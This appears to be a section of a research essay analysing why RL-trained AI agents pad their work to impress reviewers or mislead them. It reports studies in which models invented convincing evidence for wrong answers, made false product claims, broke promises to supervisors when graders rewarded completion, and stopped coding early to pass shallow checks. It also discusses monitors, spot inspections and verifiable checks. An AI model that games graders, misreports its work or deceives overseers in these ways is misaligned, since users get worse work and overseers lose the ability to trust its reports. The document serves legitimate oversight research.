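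The size of this effect is unclear. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers, as the theory predicts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects on right and wrong answers roughly cancel out in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in a related algorithm, GSPO. In a small test in *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right answers at 212. Wrong answers were already longer before training, perhaps because hard problems take more working. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model's wrong answers were longer under GRPO, but that difference alone does not show that the algorithm caused it.

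Finally, the check may have been worth making. Suppose rerunning the tests loses the user 0.1 points and has a 2% chance of catching a fault that would lose them 10. The rerun prevents an average loss of 0.2 points, so a sensible agent would do it, even though it finds nothing 98% of the time.

Each explanation predicts something different.

| Cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The display exists before reinforcement learning and is much the same whatever reviewers see |
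| Instructions | The display shrinks when the instruction is removed |
| Length drift | Low-scoring attempts grow, even in text no reviewer reads, until the algorithm is changed |
| Sensible caution | Checks cluster where mistakes are likely or expensive, and blocking them lowers success |
| Reviewers | Display grows where reviewers can see it, and grows less if they can verify the result |

Padding can have several causes at once. Comparing an agent before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the padding was there from the start, but it would not separate the reviewers' influence from length drift, because both act during the same training. Telling a trained agent that nobody will read its report would not be enough either, because a habit that reviewers rewarded can persist without them.

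### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on how reviewers' judgements change a model, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, or to write a program. For the questions, they tried a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's assessments of such arguments. For programs, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

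For each task, people then judged outputs to 250 questions or problems from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. The 35 people who reviewed answers had three minutes for each and could consult the story. The 10 who reviewed programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Approval rose in every setting, though correctness barely improved.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
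|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The figures show that this is mainly deceptive inflation. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and approval counts as a rating of 1, then correctness is the true return and approval is the apparent return. Reviewers err by either overestimating an output (E+) or underestimating it (E−), so their error rate is E+ plus E−. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. The gap between approval and correctness, which equals E+ minus E−, therefore rose by 11.2 points. The error rate rose by 7.4 points, so overestimation rose by 9.3 points and underestimation fell by 1.9.

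The small falls in underestimation and correctness technically meet the conditions for overjustification too, but with 250 questions, changes of under two points could easily be chance. In the other two settings, if we treat correctness as unchanged, underestimation rose by about 5 points with the task-specific reward and hardly moved for programs. The trained models also used different methods from the child with the broom. They invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made the faults harder to find.

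Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models improved at both tasks, and people approved their wrong outputs much less often than those of the models trained on the imperfect rewards. But people found these models' arguments about the stories unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure. An agent could remove this kind of underestimation by displaying its good work, though training only on verified outcomes gives it no reason to do so.

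### What the replication changed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the experiment. They found that the reward model for the questions had never seen the story, and that the model in training had seen only about the first 480 tokens of stories that averaged around 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of these extracts contained too little information to determine the answer. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

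They then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both the model and the reward model. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with people. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut off, but doubted that this explained most of that task's result.

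The original researchers replied, in a forum version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that omitting the story was realistic because people with limited time cannot read a long source to check every answer. This is a reasonable defence for the reward model, which stood in for a hurried reviewer. It works less well for the model in training, which can't give better answers without reading the story and so can raise its score only with more persuasive arguments. The replication gave the story to both models at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better-informed reviewer.

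Similarly, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction by 48% but also produced more empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) more cleanly varied what the reviewer knew. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers who could not see the products' full specifications. The shoppers rated the advice either immediately or after learning whether the product they chose met their needs. The advice's true value was scored as −1 if the shopper bought an unsuitable product, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on price, if they bought a suitable one. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true value fell below zero. With delayed ratings, both rose. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained on delayed ratings correctly said that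 none did.

This is good evidence that the timing of the reviews caused the false claims. But the result is again inflation, and Liang and colleagues did not measure how much effort the chatbot put into displaying good advice.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Researchers can also study a finished model by changing its beliefs about what earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this with four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from successive points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

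The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The preferences were opposed because a model that learned only that graders like a style might adopt it on the assumption that users liked it too. The researchers measured how much more often a copy used the style when graders wanted it than when users did. They repeated this with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in place of the users.

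Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The result was starker in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward completing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

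These results make it more plausible that an agent would pad its work for a grader. One of the coding styles, wrapping operations in code that catches errors, resembles a display of care, although the researchers chose it as a neutral matter of taste. But the researchers did not measure padding or its effect on task performance. Most of the tasks were also short, and the trend comes from a single training run.

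Someone could adapt the method by teaching one copy of an agent that graders reward long reports and users prefer short ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy wrote much longer reports, their length would depend on what the agent believed about graders. If both copies wrote equally long reports, reviewers might still be the cause, because an agent can learn a rewarded habit without representing the grader.

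### When the agent does too little

Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes what looks like the opposite problem. While training and testing coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests an evaluator would probably run, write a couple of easy ones and stop as soon as those passed. In the leap-day case, such an agent might test 29 February 2024 and stop when the test passes, without discovering that the program wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year.

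In Fu's explanation, the agent guesses that its grader checks only superficially and does just enough to pass. If that is right, stopping early and padding can have the same cause, because in both cases the agent puts its effort into what it has learned a grader will credit, as in Wang and Huang's model of the explanation and the repair. The two easy tests are also a display, though one that takes little effort. A reviewer who takes them as proof of a complete repair overrates the work, so stopping early is deceptive inflation if it also raises the apparent return.

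Fu does not count how often this happens and calls the reason unclear. The problem shrank considerably when the agent had better examples to imitate, or software that made it keep going, so poor examples may be part of the cause. The report still shows why total work is a bad measure of the reviewers' influence, since an agent can do less work overall and devote a larger share of it to display.

### An experiment that would settle it

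A decisive experiment would train three coding agents from the same starting model, with the same tasks, instructions and number of updates, using an algorithm that does not divide by length. Every agent would write a report, and the same AI judge would score how much the work was worth to the user. Only the judge's evidence would differ:

- for one agent, the report alone;
- for another, the report and the full trajectory;
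- for the third, the report and the results of hidden tests.

Several training runs of each kind would show how much the agents differ by chance. After training, researchers would measure true success with new hidden tests and subtract the burden of delay, reading and maintenance to get the true return. The judge would then rate all the agents from the same view, their reports alone, because apparent returns from different reviewers are not comparable. Researchers could measure effort spent on display by counting the words in reports, the checks run after the last change to the program, and the tests of code that the agent had not touched.

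The table gives invented results, using the values from the leap-day example. A working repair with a short report is worth 10, and the judge rates it at 7. The top row shows the result for the agent whose judge saw test results. Each other row shows one possible result for the agent whose judge saw only reports.

| Invented result | Repairs that work | Effort on display | J | J_obs | E+ | E− | Compared with the top row |
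|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with test results | 80% | 5% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | – |
| Pads successful repairs | 80% | 25% | 7.2 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0 | Overjustification |
| Invents tests for failed repairs | 80% | 10% | 7.8 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Deceptive inflation |
| Does both | 80% | 30% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Both |
| Extra checks catch more faults | 90% | 25% | 8.1 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0 | Neither |

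One agent pads its successful repairs, and another catches more faults. Both put the same effort into display, and the judge no longer underestimates either, but true return falls to 7.2 for the agent that pads and rises to 8.1 for the one that catches more faults. A study that counted only words and tests could not distinguish them.

The comparison could still mislead, because reports are a poorer guide to correct work than test results. Suppose the agent trained on reports never learns to pad, but repairs only 70% of the programs. Its true return is 7 and its underestimation is 2.1, both lower than in the top row, so it meets the conditions for overjustification without displaying anything. To rule this out, researchers could run each trained agent again with extra checks blocked and its report cut to two lines. If the agent had been padding successful repairs, its true return would rise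 from 7.2 back to 8.0 and its rating would drop from 8.6 to 7.0. If the checks had been catching faults, fewer repairs would work without them.

The agent whose judge sees the full trajectory helps show why reviewers reward display. If it pads much less than the agent judged on reports, the judge was rewarding padding in reports because it lacked better evidence. If only the agent judged with test results pads less, the judge probably could not tell from the trajectory whether the repair worked. If all three pad equally, the judge may favor signs of diligence whatever the evidence, or the padding may have nothing to do with the judge. A fourth agent, trained on hidden tests with no judge, would separate those two cases. If it padded as much as the others, the cause would more likely be imitation or something else unrelated to the judge.

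Small differences in success rate would take many tasks to detect. Researchers would need about 2,800 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77%, or fewer if they compared the agents task by task. They could detect differences in report length with far fewer tasks.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Li and colleagues compared agents trained with and without their monitor, but they measured deception and task success, not how much effort honest agents put into being seen to work.

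## When is visible evidence worth its cost, and how can reviewers get it more cheaply?

Filan put the objection to Emmons that anyone who cannot see what an agent did, and suspects it may hide its failures, should want proof, even if providing it slows the work. Someone who worries about an agent's conduct, or has to design the next agent, may be glad of one that takes some trouble to keep people informed.

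Emmons largely agreed. He called the loss a tax on caution and also described the incentive to inform people as a force for good in RLHF. If he could have everything else he wanted, he would always choose to be informed too. Overjustification shows that an agent sometimes cannot keep people informed and also give them everything else they want.

### What proof is worth

Whether display is a failure depends on whether the true return includes the value of informing the user. In the leap-day example, the user must also decide whether to rely on the repair. A working repair is worth 10 points, but a user who relies on a failed one loses 20 when the program crashes. Having a colleague test the program first prevents that loss and uses up 2 points. If 70% of repairs work, relying on every plain repair yields an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. Testing each one first yields 0.7 × 10 −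 2 = 5 points, so the user has each repair tested.

Now suppose the agent can produce its two-page account only when the repair works. The user can then rely on the repairs that come with an account and discard the rest. The user still loses 1 point per account, so the average is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. This padding raises the true return, so it is not overjustification. It would be overjustification only if the user lost more than about 2.9 points per account, because the user would then do better with plain repairs and the colleague's test.

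Even when reviewers are right to want proof, the same evidence from the agent loses its value if another source can provide that proof at a smaller loss of points. If an automatic test settled the matter at a loss of 0.1 points, plain repairs would be worth 6.9 points on average, and the two-page account would be a waste.

Evidence also has to bear on something the user cares about. Filan gives the example of a robot. A detailed report on the exact shade of its arm contains a lot of information but is worth nothing, while a yes or no about whether it went on a murderous rampage is very valuable.

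Visible evidence can also be useful beyond the current task. A developer who discovers from it that an agent skips installations can correct this for everyone who uses the agent later. But this benefit arises mostly while developers are still studying and training the agent. An agent that has learned to display its work will keep doing so afterwards, when the display takes effort away from every user's task and perhaps nobody learns anything from it.

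### The price of a checkable answer

A longer solution can be harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI language models on grade-school math problems. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

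The researchers then trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. The weaker model, called the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The larger model, called the prover, earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then train a new verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the cycle repeats. The sneaky solutions teach the verifier to spot persuasive mistakes.

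Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training. But it never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

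Whether checkable solutions justify losing 20 percentage points of accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a user gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses x points by acting on a wrong one. A user who cannot check the more accurate model's answers acts on all of them and gets 0.8 − 0.2x points on average. A user who can judge the other model's solutions perfectly acts only on the right ones and gets 0.6. The checkable model is therefore better when x is above 1, meaning a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the user misjudges one solution in ten, the threshold rises to about 1.6.

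The loss in performance may also be avoidable. Kim and Lee suspected that it came from training one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions checkable. They trained a solver purely for correctness and left it unchanged. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form a verifier could check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

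| Model | Correct on test problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also used small, old models, and they note that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor score. Current reasoning models can, so they could lose less performance when making their solutions easy to check.

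An agent could use the same division of labour by doing the job first and writing up the evidence only when someone asks for it, so the user wouldn't pay for accounts nobody wants to read. But readers have no way to check an agent's account of what it did on a computer against the machine, whereas they can check a proof on its own, however the solver found the answer.

More recent work measures how readable a model's written reasoning is, but not how readability affects accuracy. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time did well on both. To measure the effect on accuracy, a developer would also have to compare models trained to write more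 and less readable reasoning.

### Correcting for what the reviewer believes

Another option is to leave what the reviewer sees unchanged but interpret their choices differently during training. Emmons gave Filan the example of a person who likes red but whose screen swaps red and blue. Ordinary training would teach a model that this person likes blue, but someone who knew about the screen could correct the mistake.

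Lang and colleagues tried this on the NumPy and CUDA examples by giving the training procedure the simulated reviewer's exact beliefs. When trust in silent logs is 0.1, the reviewer values a silent log at 0.5 points. Ordinary training assigns that value to whatever produced the log. Belief-aware training treats it as an average over the two possible explanations:

0.1 × (value of a quiet success) + 0.9 × (value of skipping NumPy) = 0.5.

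This equation has two unknowns, but the other logs provide enough information to solve it because the return is a sum of rewards for individual states. When Python is absent, a failed attempt to install NumPy is worth 1 point less than doing nothing, so the same must be true when Python is present. A failed attempt is then worth −1, so skipping NumPy must be worth 0 and a quiet success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which is its true value. Training therefore selects the quiet installation.

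The table shows the policy that each kind of training selected, with its true return in brackets.

| Task and success rate | Reviewer's belief | Ordinary training | Belief-aware training | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy, 0.5 | Trust 0.1 | Verbose installation (1.5) | Quiet installation (2) | 2 |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Skip (0) | Quiet installation (2) | 2 |
| CUDA, 0.1 | Suspicion 0.9 | Open attempt (−2.5) | Stop (1) | 1 |
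| CUDA, 0.5 | Suspicion 0.5 | Discard errors (3) | Discard errors (3) | 3.5 |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the other because a successful CUDA installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the reviewer's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Each is actually worth 10 points, but a reviewer who considers them equally likely would make the same choices if a success were worth 0 points with errors logged and 20 with errors discarded. An agent trained on those values would discard its errors, and further comparisons would not correct this.

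When Emmons explained the problem to Filan, he used a simpler pair, an agent that never tried and an agent that failed and hid the error. These also leave identical logs. The CUDA example contains both pairs, whatever the chance of success. Lang and colleagues therefore attribute the good result in the other CUDA case to luck. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some values that fit the reviewer's choices perfectly lead to a worse policy than ordinary training would.

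In practice, nobody knows the reviewer's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values when the reviewer's choices leave no ambiguity about their values. Filan remarked that the theorem measures the error by the norm of a matrix, and that working through an algorithm would show which misunderstandings of the reviewer's beliefs matter.

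In the NumPy example, suppose the reviewer's trust is 0.1 but the developers assume 0.2. The inferred value of a quiet success is then 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and attempting a quiet installation is worth 0.75 on average. That is less than the 1.5 for verbose logging, so the agent goes back to overjustifying. To avoid this, the developers have to assume a trust level below 0.125. If the reviewer's trust is really 0.9, training selects the quiet installation whatever level they assume. The method therefore leaves the least room for error with suspicious reviewers, who are the ones that cause overjustification.

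Beliefs also differ from person to person. Li and colleagues object that someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for open-ended agent tasks. Emmons suggested asking a language model what a person would conclude from the observations and including its answer when training the reward model, but he offered this only as an idea to test.

Even when belief-aware training works, it gives the reviewer no more information. The reviewer with a trust of 0.1 gets the best agent but still underrates it, and cannot tell whether NumPy is available from a log that doesn't mention it. A company that chose between agents by their ratings would choose the verbose agent instead.

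### From beliefs about events to beliefs about features

Lang and Forré tried to make the approach more realistic by modelling what reviewers believe about features of the work, such as whether the crash is gone. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. If the developers had known that these evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have counted their approval toward grasping instead of hovering.

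For the leap-day repair, the unknowns are the values of a working repair and of the user's lost time. The reviewer credits the two-line report with 0.7 of a working repair and rates it at 7, so a working repair is worth 10. The reviewer credits the two-page report with a full working repair and some lost time, and rates it at 9, so the lost time is worth −1. If the reviewer had seen only two-page reports, we could have inferred only that the two values add up to 9. In general, the method can recover the values only if the reviewer's beliefs vary enough between observations to separate the features.

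Lang and Forré prove that developers don't need the exact list of features in the reviewer's head. Another list works if it can represent every pattern of values and judgements that the reviewer's own features allow, and if the reviewer's judgements are varied enough to determine all its values. A longer list makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. They suggest building such lists from large pretrained models, because researchers can already translate some of these models' internal representations into concepts people recognise. The work is theoretical, and the suggestion is preliminary.

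This approach cannot recover the value of something if the reviewer's beliefs about it never vary. If graders never open the code and assume all of it is equally easy to maintain, their ratings contain no information about how much ease of maintenance matters.

### Tools for inspecting hidden steps

A more direct remedy is to let reviewers see more. Emmons suggested tools that would let people investigate what an agent did on a computer or on the internet. These tools would take developers time to build and reviewers time to use, but he thought one could weigh that time against the gain in reward. In the NumPy example, a list of installed packages would be enough. Reviewers would value a quiet success at 5 and a skipped installation at 0, and training would select the quiet installation.

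Inspection has an advantage over display because it uses resources only on the jobs that reviewers check. Suppose inspecting a job uses resources worth 2 points, while verbose logging makes an average job worth half a point less to the user. If reviewers inspect 10,000 jobs during training and the agent then does a million for users, the total loss is 20,000 points from inspection and 500,000 from verbose logging. Display causes the smaller loss only when an agent does few jobs for each one that reviewers inspect.

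Reviewers still can't see what a tool does not record. A list of packages shows that NumPy is present, but not that it works. Access to a record also doesn't ensure that anyone understands it. For example, the AI judges did worse than chance on long trajectories.

Reviewers could also question the agent. Lang and colleagues think this would help, but it requires finding out what the agent actually knows, which is still an unsolved problem. The agent could ask the questions instead, but Filan pointed out that under ordinary RLHF, it could ask what the user wants, ignore the answer and do the easiest thing that looks the same.

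Li and colleagues use a model to inspect agents' work. This monitor reads the whole trajectory and quotes evidence of any deception, another model checks the accusation, and a confirmed accusation lowers the agent's reward. In a simulated online shop, they gave agents two tools that made the task easier but were off limits. One agent trained this way completed 85.9% of its tasks without using the tools, while the same model trained only for apparent success completed none without them. But the monitor penalises only deception, so an agent would still earn more reward for writing a truthful but needless two-page account if reviewers liked it.

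### A few full reviews among many cheap ones

When a full inspection is impractical to do every time, reviewers can do it occasionally. Lang and colleagues mention this in a sentence, citing work by Mallen and Belrose. The number of full inspections needed depends on how they affect the agent's score.

Suppose that a full review sets the score on a share a of NumPy jobs, and that a review of the log alone sets it on the rest. If t is the reviewer's trust in silent logs, the average scores are

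- quiet installation: 2a + (1 − a) × (2.5t − 0.5);
- verbose installation: 1.5;
- skipping NumPy: (1 − a) × 5t.

A reviewer with no trust in silent logs would have to review more than 80% of jobs in full before the quiet installation scored best. Even at the most favourable level of trust, about 0.6, the reviewer would have to review more than half. Mixing in a few accurate scores therefore does little, because the average still depends mostly on the inaccurate ones.

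Rare reviews can work if they carry a penalty, as ticket inspections on trains do. Suppose reviewers trust silent logs completely, but review 5% of jobs in full and subtract F points if the agent skipped the installation without saying so. Installing quietly then scores 2, and skipping scores 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × F on average. If F is above 55, skipping scores lower, so the agent has no reason to skip the work or to add evidence that it was done.

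Such a large penalty magnifies the effect of mistakes in the full reviews. If reviewers mistook a third of successful quiet installations for skipped ones, the average score for quiet installation would fall from 2 to about 1.5, and verbose logging would become attractive again. The agent might also take a long time to learn from a penalty it encounters so seldom. And occasional reviews can miss rare failures. Even fifty full reviews without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

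### Waiting for the consequences

Reviewers can instead wait to see how the work turns out. Delayed ratings led to better advice in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, and they should also give agents less reason to make a show of diligence. If a repaired program has already run without trouble on 29 February, its user does not need a two-page account to know that the repair works.

The obvious drawback is the delay. A leap day comes once every four years, whereas Cursor updates its coding model as often as every five hours. Simulation can shorten the wait. The user can set a test computer's clock to 29 February, and the experiment used simulated shoppers. But the rating then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

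A delayed rating also covers only what has happened by the time the user gives it. It would not account for the program wrongly treating 2100 as a leap year, or for the hours someone will spend maintaining the fourteen extra tests. Harm that the user never notices, such as a leaked password, would not affect the rating.

Luck also adds noise to delayed ratings. Trying to install CUDA is the right decision on a machine where it has an even chance of working, but a user who rates the attempt after it fails will mark it down. Good and bad luck should average out over many jobs, so delayed ratings need more data than ratings of the decision itself by someone who understood the odds.

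### Letting a program check the result

If a program can check whether the work succeeded, the reward need not depend on the agent's report. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides such checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and image editors. The checks examine saved files, settings and other parts of the application's state. Each task has about seven checks on average, and the agent's reward is the share that pass.

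To test the checks, the researchers had people judge 120 completed attempts. The program's verdict matched the human verdict on 113 of them, while the verdict of an AI judge, which read the agent's steps and looked at selected screenshots, matched on 95. Screenshots can make a failed task look finished. For example, if an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screen looks almost right, but the file shows the mistake.

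The program's lead over the AI judge depended on debugging. Before a final round of repairs, the program's checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time, compared with 79% for the judge. To find faults, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checks were wrong on 76 of them. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of those errors, and agreement with people rose to 94.1%. The language model was therefore useful for debugging the checks, even though an AI judge agreed with people less often than the checks did.

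The figure of 113 out of 120 also applies only to tasks that suit this method. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that had at least one requirement their programs could not reliably check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains the required boxes and arrow, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the right two boxes. Layout and appearance are similarly hard to check.

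Checks can also miss harm that nobody thought to test for. A check that the leap-day crash is gone would pass even if the agent also added fourteen unnecessary tests. Partial credit is another weakness, because training on it could give an agent most of the reward for work that the user cannot use. GPT-5.4 earned 88.4% of the available reward in these tasks but fully completed only 68.3% of them.

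However, a program that checks most of a job reduces what the agent needs to show. For the diagram, a reviewer could settle the remaining question in a few seconds from one screenshot of the finished arrow. The agent would not need to describe how it drew the boxes, because the program would already have confirmed that they were there.
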